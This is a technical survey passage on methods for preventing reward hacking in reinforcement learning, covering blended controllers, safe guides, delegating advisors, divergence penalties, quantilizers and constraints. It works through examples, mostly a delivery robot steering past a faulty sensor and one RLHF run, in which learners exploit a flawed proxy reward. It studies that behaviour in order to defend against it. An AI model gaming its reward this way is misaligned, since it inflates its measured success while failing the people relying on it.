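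Tian and colleagues pretrain the focus module to give the controller a weight of at least 0.999 everywhere. At that weight, the robot's action lies a thousandth of the way from the controller's choice to the learner's, and the learner's random exploration shrinks by the same factor. They show that, on average, the blended action is the one that minimises

(distance to the learner's mean action) + β/(1 − β) × (distance to the controller's action),

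where both distances are squared and scaled by the learner's variance. The pull towards the controller is 999 at the start, 1 when β reaches 0.5, and 0 when β does.

They also bound how far the blend's expected return can differ from the controller's. The bound is a constant times (1 − β) times the gap between the two actions. The proof applies the gap at one state to all states, so it is safer to use the largest gap at any state. The proof requires a reward that changes smoothly with the action, but this need not be the reward the learner optimises, so the bound would also limit losses of true reward. However, the constant grows with the number of states and with 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. The experiments use γ = 0.99, which makes 1/(1 − γ)² alone equal to 10,000.

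The focus module learns its weight by maximising the critic's estimate of future reward:

β′(s) = argmax over β in [0, 1] of E[Q(s, β a_reg(s) + (1 − β) a_rl(s))].

The designers set the initial bound, and the critic's estimates determine when it stops applying in each state. A critic tends to overestimate the value of actions in states the robot has rarely visited. But those states have little effect on the module, because it updates slowly and trains on past experience, so the controller keeps most of its weight in those states until the robot has more data.

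The tests used four simulated systems in which an unsafe state ended the episode. Two regulate blood glucose, one with insulin alone and one with insulin and glucagon. The third is a chemical reactor, and the fourth is a cart that balances a pole. The table gives the number of failures in the first 100 training episodes, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Insulin | Insulin and glucagon | Reactor | Cart and pole |
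|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual policy learning | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| SAC alone | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |

RL-AR had no failures in 500 episodes on each system. This is strong evidence of safety, though the true failure rate on each system could still be as high as roughly 0.6%. Residual policy learning started from the same kind of controller but failed several times per run, which Tian and colleagues attribute to its unregularised correction. After training, RL-AR's return roughly matched SAC's on the cart and pole and exceeded it on the other three systems.

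RL-AR achieved this with a controller whose model was badly wrong. In the insulin task, the real rate at which insulin's effect fades was about 65% below the controller's estimate, and the effect's real strength was 67% below. One parameter in the two-drug task was 88% below its estimate and another was four times too high. Tian and colleagues then varied two parameters of the insulin task to find where RL-AR failed. It failed only when both were at or below three-eighths of their estimated values, and the controller's misleading model caused every failure.

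### When the reward is wrong

All these tests concern errors in the controller's model of the environment, and none puts an error in the reward. The reward functions subtract 10,000 or more for crossing a safety limit, so unsafe behaviour also scores badly. Tian and colleagues also set the controller's cost to minus the learner's reward. As in guided policy search, the controller would therefore favour the same hacks as the learner, except where its safety limits ruled them out. A controller with an independent objective could replace it without any change to the blending formula.

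But even an independent controller eventually loses its influence. Tian and colleagues prove that if the learner converges to a unique best policy, and the controller's policy is different, then the best weight for the controller is zero, and the blend converges to the policy the learner would have reached without the controller. They present this as freedom from bias, and a doctor would want it for a patient whose insulin response differs from the estimate. But if the reward is wrong and the learner converges to a policy that hacks it, the same theorem guarantees that the blend will converge to that policy too.

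Suppose the delivery robot steers with a number between 0 and 1. The controller outputs 0, which sends the robot along route B, and the learner outputs 1, which sends it past the sensor. As steering goes from 0 to 1, logged deliveries rise steadily from 2 to 10 and real ones fall from 2 to 0. When the controller's weight β is 0.999, the robot logs 2.008 deliveries and makes 1.998, so the harm is negligible. But the logged score rises by 8 for every unit of weight that moves from the controller to the learner, so the updates keep lowering β until the robot makes no deliveries. A hack that raised the logged score more would give the focus module a larger gradient and lower β faster.

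The blend protects better against a narrow hack. If the sensor responds only when steering exceeds 0.9, small deviations gain the robot nothing, and the blended action can't reach the sensor's range until β is below 0.1. The critic's extrapolation might still push the robot toward the hack, but no real reward would encourage it.

Tian and colleagues found that β fell fastest when the controller performed worst. In one test with very large model errors, the controller failed at first, and the quick handover to the learner let the system recover. A wrong reward would produce the same pattern even with an excellent controller, because the focus module receives only the critic's higher rating for the learner's action.

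A permanent minimum for β would leave the controller some influence. With a minimum of 0.5, the robot in the example would steer at 0.5, and it would log 6 deliveries but make only 1. The minimum would also halve every legitimate correction to the controller's actions. A better test for handing over control would use evidence from outside the reward, such as a sample of confirmed deliveries.

### A guide that never sees the reward

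In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) present SaGui, which bases the handover on a separate signal, a safety cost that the environment gives alongside the reward. An episode counts as safe if its expected total cost stays below a threshold. A "guide" first trains in a laboratory or simulator, where accidents are acceptable. It receives the safety cost but, instead of a task reward, earns a bonus for the distance it moves at each step and for varying its actions, so it learns to explore widely and safely.

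The designers then reveal the real task, and a second policy, the student, starts to learn it. The student's objective includes the task reward plus

w log π_guide(a | s),

which favours actions that the guide would be likely to take. The weight w is the same multiplier that the algorithm uses to enforce the safety threshold. It is high while the student is unsafe and falls as the student becomes safe. The guide can also take direct control. In the better of two versions, the student begins each episode, and after the first step that incurs a cost, the guide drives until the episode ends. The first unsafe step still happens, which the threshold on total cost allows for.

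Yang and colleagues tested SaGui on three simulated navigation tasks with ten runs each. SaGui stayed within the safety threshold throughout training. Only one other method did, and it used an expert already trained on the target task. A version that shifted gradually from guide to student did not combine the two policies safely on the two harder tasks. Starting the learner from a pretrained safe policy also didn't work well. When the student collected all the data, it exceeded the threshold early in training. Having the guide collect all the data kept training safe, but the student did not learn a safe, high-scoring policy.

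The guide never receives the task reward, so a fault in that reward can't steer it the way it could steer a controller optimised on the learner's cost. The handover doesn't depend on the reward either. These are advantages over RL-AR, but only for hacks that incur a safety cost. If passing the faulty sensor incurs no safety cost, the guide will not intervene, and w will fall while the student takes route C on every trip. The guide might also speed up discovery of the hack. It learned to range widely, so its trips may well pass the sensor, and the student trains on those trips with the logged reward.

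If the designers do assign a cost of 1 to route C, the threshold still applies after the guide is gone. With a threshold of 0.1 per trip, the student's highest-scoring permitted policy takes C on 10% of trips, the most the threshold allows, because C logs more deliveries than B. It takes B on the rest. On average, this policy logs 2.8 deliveries and makes 1.8, whereas always taking B logs 2 and makes 2.

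The safety of the transfer depends on the simulator. Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in training remains safe in the real task if the real threshold is no stricter than the training threshold and the guide's inputs contain everything that determines future costs. If the costs differ between the simulator and the real task, the guide's training may not help.

### An advisor for unfamiliar situations

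A learner can also keep control by default and ask for help when it is unsure. Researchers have studied this arrangement mainly in theory, and their first concern was irreversible mistakes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example with two environments. In the first, one action earns a reward of 1 per step, and the other leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out by experiment without risking getting stuck at 0, so no algorithm does well in both.

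Kosoy adds an advisor. At each step the learner either acts or delegates, which means letting the advisor act and observing its choice. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour, and drops any whose probability falls too low. It periodically samples one hypothesis according to its current probability and follows the best policy for it. The learner takes an action only if the advisor would have some chance of taking it under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it delegates.

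The guarantee requires the true environment to be on the list and the advisor to be "ε-sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-run value and that in every state it takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε. The advisor can otherwise be quite bad at the task. Under these conditions, Kosoy bounds the regret, which is the gap between the learner's expected reward and the best possible. If the planning horizon grows from 10,000 steps to 100 million, the bound on average regret per step falls to a tenth and the bound on the number of delegations rises tenfold. Over long horizons, the learner therefore needs help on a smaller share of steps and does nearly as well as the best policy.

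The theorem uses one given reward throughout, including to define an optimal action. Suppose the reward is the delivery log and the advisor, unaware of the fault, takes route C once in a hundred trips. No route does lasting damage, so this advisor is ε-sane for any ε below 0.01, and the theorem implies that the learner will end up taking C almost always. If the advisor never takes C, it isn't ε-sane, because C is the optimal action according to the log. The check on actions might still stop the learner from taking C, but the theorem no longer applies. The basic guarantee therefore protects against irreversible mistakes, but when the reward is wrong, it can guarantee that the learner will hack it.

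An earlier version, Kosoy's (2017) *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, covers some wrong rewards by allowing for "corrupt" states, in which both the reward signal and the advisor become unreliable. The proof requires that the advisor never move from an uncorrupted state to a corrupt one, and that some nearly optimal action always avoid corruption. It treats every corrupt state as an inescapable one with zero reward, so the learner has no reason to go there. If the faulty sensor is treated as a corrupt state and the advisor never passes it, the bound holds for real deliveries.

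This guarantees protection against hacks outside the intended region without requiring the designers to list them. But the advisor has to avoid every one, and a single accidental trip past the sensor violates that assumption. Kosoy calls the requirement unrealistic for humans, since it assumes an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe. The guarantee also doesn't cover hacks inside the region. If parcels on route B arrive damaged and the advisor sometimes takes B, the reward is wrong in a state that the theorem requires to be uncorrupted.

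*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, another variant, removes the proxy, so the learner has no logged score to exploit. The learner knows neither the environment nor the reward, and has to infer the reward from the choices of an advisor that knows both. But the advisor must be much better, because its most likely action has to be the optimal one.

### A pessimistic learner with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, require much less of the human mentor. Their learner assigns a probability to each of a set of world-models. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%, and picks the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor according to their current probabilities.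 If the mentor's expected reward in that sample exceeds the learner's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts.

Suppose the delivery robot gives probability 0.90 to a model in which it logs ten deliveries on route C, and 0.08 to one in which it ends up in a ditch on C with almost no reward. If the models it considers must cover 85% of the probability, it considers only the first and takes C. If they must cover 95%, it considers both. The worst case for C is then the ditch, so B is the better choice.

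Cohen and Hutter prove that the learner's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. They assume that the learner's models include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that observed rewards stay above some positive minimum. The mentor doesn't have to be competent, and the environment can have traps and change over time. Unlike Kosoy's results, these describe behavior in the limit and give no rate of convergence. Exact computation is also intractable in general.

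Both results measure value by observed reward. The pessimistic robot avoids C because C might score badly. If it learns from the mentor's trips that C reliably logs ten, the ditch model becomes improbable and the robot has a strong reason to take C itself. The robot also stops deferring, because the mentor's suggestions then rarely look better than its own plan.

Their other theorem is more useful here because it doesn't depend on the reward being right. For any event in a chosen complexity class, a pessimistic enough learner will, with high probability, never cause it before the mentor does. Designers don't need to know how to specify the event. If no one has ever driven past the sensor, the robot probably won't either, whatever the log would record.

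If the mentor makes even one such trip, that protection is lost, though larger events, such as passing the sensor on every trip for a week, can still be unprecedented. Hacks made of ordinary actions are harder to cover. Each trip on route B has a precedent, and if the robot has no sensor for damaged parcels, the damage never enters the history that its models describe. Designers could raise the level of pessimism to cover more kinds of event, but this could also block improvements on the mentor's performance, which usually require causing something for the first time.

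## Penalties for departing from a reference policy

A penalty for departing from a reference policy is more gradual than the all-or-nothing rule set by a mentor's precedent, under which the learner may drive past the sensor on every trip once the mentor has done so. With the penalty, the learner may do anything the reference does, but it is penalized for doing it more often than the reference does. The reference stays fixed throughout training, whereas the limits in guided policy search move with the learner.

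The most familiar version comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements of its answers. Write π₀ for the reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The learner maximises

J_proxy(π) − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the actions the learner takes, and β sets the price. In the gradient estimator, this means replacing a rollout's reward R(τ) with R(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)). Training normally starts from the reference, where the log-ratio is zero, so a hack costs nothing extra the first time the learner samples it. The price rises only as the hack becomes more common.

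### Three routes with a KL penalty

For a one-step choice, the best policy under this objective multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(R/β) and rescales. With the delivery robot's starting policy as the reference, this gives:

| β | Route A | Route B | Route C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.108 | 1.098 |
| 10 | 88.9% | 10.8% | 0.2% | 1.130 | 1.106 |
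| 3.7 | 86.4% | 12.5% | 1.1% | 1.223 | 1.114 |
| 2 | 78.0% | 14.2% | 7.8% | 1.844 | 1.063 |
| 1 | 9.7% | 2.9% | 87.4% | 8.894 | 0.155 |

At β = 2 all three routes have the same penalised reward, 1.285, so the learner gains nothing by shifting further. For route C, this is the logged reward of 10 minus a penalty of about 8.7. The true reward is lower than the reference policy's, as it is for any β below about 2.4. Even at the best β, about 3.7, the true reward is only 1.114 out of a possible 2.

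The exponential causes this. Lowering β raises B's probability relative to A's by a factor of exp(1/β), but it raises C's by exp(9/β), the ninth power of that factor. At β = 3.7, B's probability relative to A's has risen by 31%, while C's has risen more than elevenfold. When the penalty is weak enough to move the robot from A to B, C is already more likely than either.

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio π/π₀ and subtracts 1, whereas the KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm. Always taking B, the good route, has a KL divergence of 2.3 from the reference, and always taking C, the hack, has one of 6.9, so the KL penalty is three times as large for the hack. The chi-squared divergences are 9.1 and 999, which makes the hack's penalty 110 times as large.

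A chi-squared penalty with weight λ multiplies each route's probability by 1 + (R − R̄)/(2λ), where R̄ is the reference's average reward, as long as this makes no probability negative. C's factor therefore grows linearly with its advantage rather than exponentially. As λ falls, A's probability reaches zero when the robot takes B on 91.7% of trips and C on 8.3%, which gives a true reward of 1.83. Lowering λ further only moves trips from B to C.

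### A lower bound on true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a chi-squared penalty from their definition of a proxy, which requires a correlation r > 0 between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Let σ_proxy and σ_true be the standard deviations of the two rewards on that behaviour, let μ_π be the occupancy measure of policy π, and let J be the average discounted reward per step. Their Theorem 5.1 states that

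[J_true(π) − J_true(π₀)] / σ_true ≥ (1/r) { [J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(π₀)] / σ_proxy − √[(1 − r²) χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_π₀)] }.

The left side is the gain in true reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The first term on the right is the gain in proxy reward, which the designers can measure. The second is the penalty for departing from the reference policy, which is zero if the two rewards are perfectly correlated and grows as the correlation weakens.

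To prove this, we standardise both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, and call them Z_proxy and Z_true. The difference Z_proxy − rZ_true then has variance 1 − r² under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving away from the reference can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the reference times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Z_proxy − rZ_true can therefore contribute at most √[(1 − r²)χ²] to the proxy's gain, and the rest of the gain must come from true reward.

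Multiplying through by constants gives an objective that a learner can optimise:

maximise J_proxy(π) − λ √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_π₀), with λ = σ_proxy √(1 − r²).

Laidlaw and colleagues show that the bound does not guarantee more true reward for a worse proxy, despite its factor of 1/r. The bound is at most √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, and this fraction shrinks to about r/2 as the correlation r weakens.

The theorem applies only if the learner never visits a state-action pair that the reference policy never visits. Under that condition, a policy that exactly maximises the bound cannot reward hack, because the reference policy scores zero on the bound and the maximum cannot be lower. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement over the reference. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct one environment in which some permitted policy raises both the proxy and true rewards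 but no policy raises the bound above zero, and another in which maximising the bound yields the best possible true reward.

### The bound applied to the robot

For the delivery robot, r is 0.64, σ_proxy is 0.41 and σ_true is 0.30. Always taking B raises true reward by 3.0 standard deviations, but the theorem's bound for that policy is −0.21, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best route is better than the starting policy.

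No bound that uses only the true reward's mean, standard deviation and correlation with the log could be much higher than the theorem's. With only three routes, exactly two possible true rewards match these values. One is the actual reward, in which routes A, B and C deliver 1, 2 and 0 parcels. In the other, A is worth 1.09, B 1.04 and C about 10.6, so the sensor is roughly right and B is slightly worse than A. Always taking B would then lose 0.20 standard deviations.

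The learner does well under the penalised objective by hedging between these two worlds. With the theorem's weight, λ = 0.31, the robot takes B on 86% of trips and hacks by taking C on the other 14%. The bound guarantees a gain of 1.5 standard deviations and the actual gain is 2.1, for a true reward of 1.73. This is a much better result than any KL penalty gives, despite the hacking.

Choosing λ also requires knowing the correlation r. This correlation depends heavily on the reference policy's rarest behaviour, which is also the hardest to sample. If designers check only 64 trips, they will probably estimate r as 1. The formula then sets λ to zero, and the robot takes C every time. Even if they estimate r as 0.8 instead of the correct 0.64, the penalised optimum is still C on every trip.

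Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a learned reward's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. Training a reward model already aims to make this kind of error small, but the average has to include rare cases.

### Actions or states

RLHF usually compares the probabilities of actions, while Theorem 5.1 compares occupancy measures. The two comparisons can give very different results in a task with many steps, because small changes in behaviour can accumulate. Laidlaw and colleagues found an example in simulated glucose control, where the proxy reward puts the monetary cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference's actions, but the patient's typical glucose levels were far outside the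 healthy range.

They prove that this can defeat almost any penalty on action probabilities. Their counterexample has a good state and a bad state that cannot be left. At each step in the good state, the reference policy has a small probability of moving to the bad one. The proxy swaps the values of these two states but is right about the others. If the reference leaves the good state with probability 1% and the learner with 2%, the KL divergence between their actions there is only 0.004. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the bad state's share of the time spent in the two rises from a half to two thirds. Moving the discount factor closer to 1 can make the action penalty arbitrarily small while the loss of true reward stays substantial. The result covers KL, chi-squared and every other divergence in the same family, whatever the scale of the penalty.

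In today's standard RLHF, the two kinds of penalty are equal because the model makes a one-step choice: it receives a prompt and returns one answer. If each token counts as a separate action, the two are still equal for KL, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ as models train on long conversations and with tools.

### Estimating the penalty with a discriminator

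Nobody can compute an occupancy measure directly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), instead estimates the ratio of the learner's occupancy measure to the reference policy's. It does this with a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the reference's. If training succeeds, the discriminator's output d(s, a) equals log(μ_π/μ_π₀).

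Each iteration collects rollouts from both policies, updates the discriminator and uses its output to estimate χ². The algorithm then replaces each reward in the learner's rollouts with

R′(s, a) = R_proxy(s, a) − (λ/√χ²) e^{d(s, a)},

and improves the policy with PPO. A constant offset in the penalty makes no difference to the gradient. Because the ratio enters through an exponential, a few large outputs can dominate. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore cap the penalty and drop the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ². Without the cap, numerical errors stopped training altogether. A cap makes sense for stability, but it also means that a hack whose reward exceeds the largest possible penalty can still pay.

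They tested ORPO in four simulated environments and compared KL with chi-squared penalties in a fifth, RLHF. The reference policy for traffic imitated a standard model of human driving. The one for glucose control imitated a conventional insulin controller, and the one for a simulated pandemic imitated a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes and is rewarded for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The reference policy there was trained on the true reward, then changed to take a random action 10% of the time. The RLHF test used a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward.

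The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Traffic and glucose are in thousands, and the occupancy rows use state-action pairs.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
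| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

All four penalties prevented the collapse. In glucose control, the action penalties did no better than the reference policy, but the occupancy penalties achieved about 81% (KL) and 86% (chi-squared) of the improvement from training on the true reward. The choice between actions and occupancy mattered more there than the choice between KL and chi-squared. In the tomato environment, both choices mattered, and the best penalised policy beat the one trained on the true reward, so the last row isn't a strict upper limit.

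In RLHF, the main advantage of the chi-squared penalty over KL was reliability. Of the nine weights tried for each penalty, five beat the reference with chi-squared and two with KL. When another language model compared the trained models' answers with the reference's, the models trained with chi-squared won 52% to 54% of comparisons in every run. Those trained with KL won between 12% and 54%, because one of the five runs hacked the reward.

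These figures show each penalty at its best weight, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. Designers who need a proxy can't choose the weight this way. In the traffic environment, the best weight for the chi-squared occupancy penalty gave a true reward of −1,150. At a quarter of that weight, the median was −54,350, almost as bad as with no penalty.

A heavier penalty also didn't always make the policy safe. The largest weight tested for glucose control was σ_proxy, which is at least as large as any the theorem recommends. Yet with that weight, the occupancy penalty produced −113,300, well below the reference policy's −72,600. An exact optimum couldn't do worse than the reference policy under the theorem's assumptions, so the algorithm's approximations apparently broke the guarantee.

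### Planning for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation but treat the true reward as an adversary's choice. The adversary may pick any reward with correlation r to the proxy and a fixed mean and standard deviation under the reference. The learner picks the policy whose worst case is best. This looks like a game that would need its own training loop, but the adversary's best reply has a closed form, so the learner only has to maximise

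r E_π[Z_proxy] − √(1 − r²) √(χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_π₀) − E_π[Z_proxy]²).

Here E_π[Z_proxy] is the standardised proxy's average under the learner. The objective is a lower bound on the gain in true reward, measured in standard deviations. Compared with ORPO's objective, it gives the penalty more weight relative to the proxy, by a factor of 1/r. Its penalty also leaves out the part of the departure that directly follows the proxy, since the correlation already accounts for it.

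For the delivery robot, the best policy under this objective is the one that takes B on 92% of trips and C on 8%, with a true reward of 1.83. This policy does equally well in both possible worlds, so the adversary gains nothing by switching between them. The robust objective is also less sensitive to errors in r than ORPO's. It gives the same policy for any assumed correlation below about 0.79, but above that its policy too takes C on every trip.

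In Liu and colleagues' experiments on the same five kinds of environment, the robust policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO and competitive true rewards. The first result is unsurprising, since their method optimises worst-case return. For a more independent test, they drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic environments. The robust policy had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, though the differences between methods shrank as the correlation fell.

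They also found that ORPO's discriminator received too few updates in each iteration to learn the ratio accurately, which let the policy behave in ways that the reference policy rarely or never did. Training the discriminator longer greatly reduced this behaviour, even with ORPO's objective unchanged. More data would help only slowly, because their bound on the estimation error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many samples.

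Some of the most dangerous behaviour remains hard to measure. When a policy visited state-action pairs outside the reference policy's range, Liu and colleagues excluded those rollouts from the worst-case return and reported how often they occurred. They detected no such pairs in the pandemic and glucose environments, but they warn that the discriminator may have missed rare events.

A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and headway in traffic. This rules out many implausible worst-case rewards, and designers can see from the worst-case weights which part of the reward a policy would exploit. This version did best when the assumption held, but its performance declined when the true reward used features missing from training. The general version's performance hardly changed in that case.

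Liu and colleagues choose r by training with several values and keeping the policy with the best worst-case return. Unlike ORPO's procedure, this doesn't require the true reward. But the worst case itself depends on r, so a policy with a high worst-case return under the wrong correlation may have a low one under the real correlation.

### Heavy tails and uncertain imitators

A reward can also contain errors too large for a KL penalty to control. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, where large values become rare very quickly, from heavy-tailed ones. It proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward despite being no more useful than the base model.

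For example, suppose the reference produces an answer whose reward is too high by more than x with probability 1/x². Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion answers. A learner that produces them once in a thousand answers raises its average reward by at least 1,000, while the other 99.9% of its answers stay the same. Its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.02. If the probability of an error above x were e^(−x) instead, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 1,000.

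The square-root chi-squared penalty does better on this example because its divergence term is about 1,000 and grows as fast as the reward. If the tail is heavier, and errors above x have probability 1/x, the term is only about 1 and this penalty fails too. Theorem 5.1 avoids this problem by assuming that the proxy has a finite standard deviation.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors are light-tailed, relaxing the KL penalty can lead to arbitrarily high usefulness. They measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, but they caution that heavy tails are common elsewhere and could appear in future sources of reward. Light tails also aren't sufficient in every setting. In the delivery robot example, the log is never off by more than ten, but that error falls on the one route with no real deliveries.

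Another problem is that the reference policy is often a network trained to imitate people, so the penalty measures how far the learner departs from the network's prediction of what people would do. That prediction may be excellent in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones a well-calibrated imitator has to remain uncertain, so it assigns some probability to actions that no person would take.

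Suppose no driver has ever taken route C, and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1% only because it has seen few trips near that turning. The penalty is the same as if the imitator had watched drivers take C once in a thousand trips, so the first table still applies. A learner that switches permanently to C incurs a KL divergence of 6.9, no matter how strongly the drivers would object. Better training wouldn't necessarily help, because the uncertainty is a reasonable response to missing data. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic learner would defer to the mentor in cases like this, at least while it remained unsure.

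### Sampling from the best of the reference

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit optimisation without a penalty. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible actions by proxy reward, then samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their probabilities under the reference. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference, so expected harm can rise by at most a factor of 1/q, however harmful any individual action is.

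With q = 0.1, the delivery robot takes B on 99% of trips and C on 1%, for a true reward of 1.98. This is the best result of any method here, because the top tenth of the reference's behaviour happens to be almost all B. With q = 0.001, the top fraction is route C alone. A designer who doesn't know how common the hack is can't tell which q is safe, though the cap makes it easy to compute the consequences of a given guess.

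The guarantee is strongest when q is large, but a large q keeps the robot close to the reference. In a long task, the reference might complete the whole sequence well only once in a million attempts. A quantilizer would need a q of about one in a million to complete it reliably, and its bound would then allow a million times as much harm as the reference causes.

### Whether any weight would work

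All these penalties can work only if some setting separates the good behaviour from the hack. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests this in four gridworlds before proposing a filter on the learner's experience as an alternative. In each gridworld, it compares three policies: a safe reference trained where the hack was impossible, a hacking policy trained on the proxy, and an intended policy trained on the true reward. The test is whether any weight λ ranks the intended policy above the other two.

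Let D be a policy's divergence from the reference. To beat the reference, the intended policy's gain in proxy reward must exceed λ times its own D, so λ can't be too large. To beat the hack, λ has to be large enough for the hack's extra divergence to cancel its extra reward. If the hack lies further from the reference than the intended policy does, the weight must satisfy

(J_hack − J_intended) / (D_hack − D_intended) < λ < (J_intended − J_reference) / D_intended,

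with J measured by the proxy. For the delivery robot with KL divergence, λ would have to be above 1.74 and below 0.39, which is impossible. With the square root of chi-squared it has to lie between 0.280 and 0.296.

Opryshko and colleagues estimated the quantities from 1,000 rollouts and repeated the test for ten seeds. They added randomness to the trained policies in two ways, using either softmax or a 5% chance of a random action. The table gives the percentage of seeds for which a suitable weight existed.

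| Randomness | Divergence | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomatoes | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In the last gridworld, a switch changes the logged reward for a rock from −1 to +10, while a diamond still earns 1. No seed had a suitable weight there under any of the four combinations. In the other gridworlds, success depended heavily on how the policies were randomised, and a weight that worked for one seed might not have worked for the others.

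The test is strict in one respect, because it compares only three fixed policies, and a learner trained with a penalty could settle on a fourth. For example, the test leaves out the robot's mixtures of B and C, which earn far more true reward than the reference. An empty range for λ therefore shows that the penalty can't select the intended policy, but not that training would end in a hack.

### The cost of a weak reference

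The tomato results also suggest how much the reference matters. Laidlaw and colleagues' reference had learned from the true reward and made random mistakes 10% of the time, so it was already close to the best policy. Opryshko and colleagues used a related gridworld but fixed the reference at a policy pretrained in a simplified version of the task, and found a suitable penalty weight in at most 30% of seeds. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but any penalty is harder to set when the intended policy is far from the reference.

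Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the reference policy is within a small margin of the best possible true reward, a policy whose bound is above zero is also within that margin. But in the pandemic simulation, even the best of their penalties, a KL penalty on states alone, achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that training on the true reward gave.

The result is similar for the delivery robot. If its reference policy took B on 90% of trips and A on 9.9%, the best KL penalty would achieve a true reward of 1.91, only slightly more than the 1.90 the reference policy earns alone.

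*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* instead uses a weak reference policy to collect human feedback on the proxy reward. It trains a policy on the proxy, shows people rollouts from that policy beside rollouts from the reference, and asks which they prefer. It then learns a correction to the proxy from their answers and trains again. The method is designed to leave the reward alone where the proxy ranked a pair correctly, and otherwise to favour lowering the reward of the worse rollout over raising that of the better one, since proxies tend to err by rewarding bad behaviour too generously. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, it needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

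For the delivery robot, comparing one trip on route C with an ordinary trip on route A could be enough to reveal the faulty sensor. The reference policy only has to be better than the hack for this to work, and the learner can then take route B without being penalized for departing from the reference. But the robot has to perform the hack before anyone can correct the reward.

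## Hard limits on actions and states

A hard limit can stop a hack before anyone has seen it happen. If the designers close route C before the robot's first trip, the sensor's reward never enters the training data, and nobody has to find the right penalty or compare rollouts afterwards. But the designers have to say in advance what the robot must not do, and a program has to recognise it in time to stop it.

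### Limits on average and limits at every step

Researchers usually write limits as a constrained Markov decision process. Each state-action pair has a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward, and the learner has to

maximise J_proxy(π) such that J_c(π) ≤ α,

where J_c is the expected total discounted cost and α is a budget. As Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain, the budget determines what kind of limit this is. With a budget of zero, the policy can never visit a state-action pair that has a cost. With a positive budget, it can visit such pairs as long as the average cost stays low enough.

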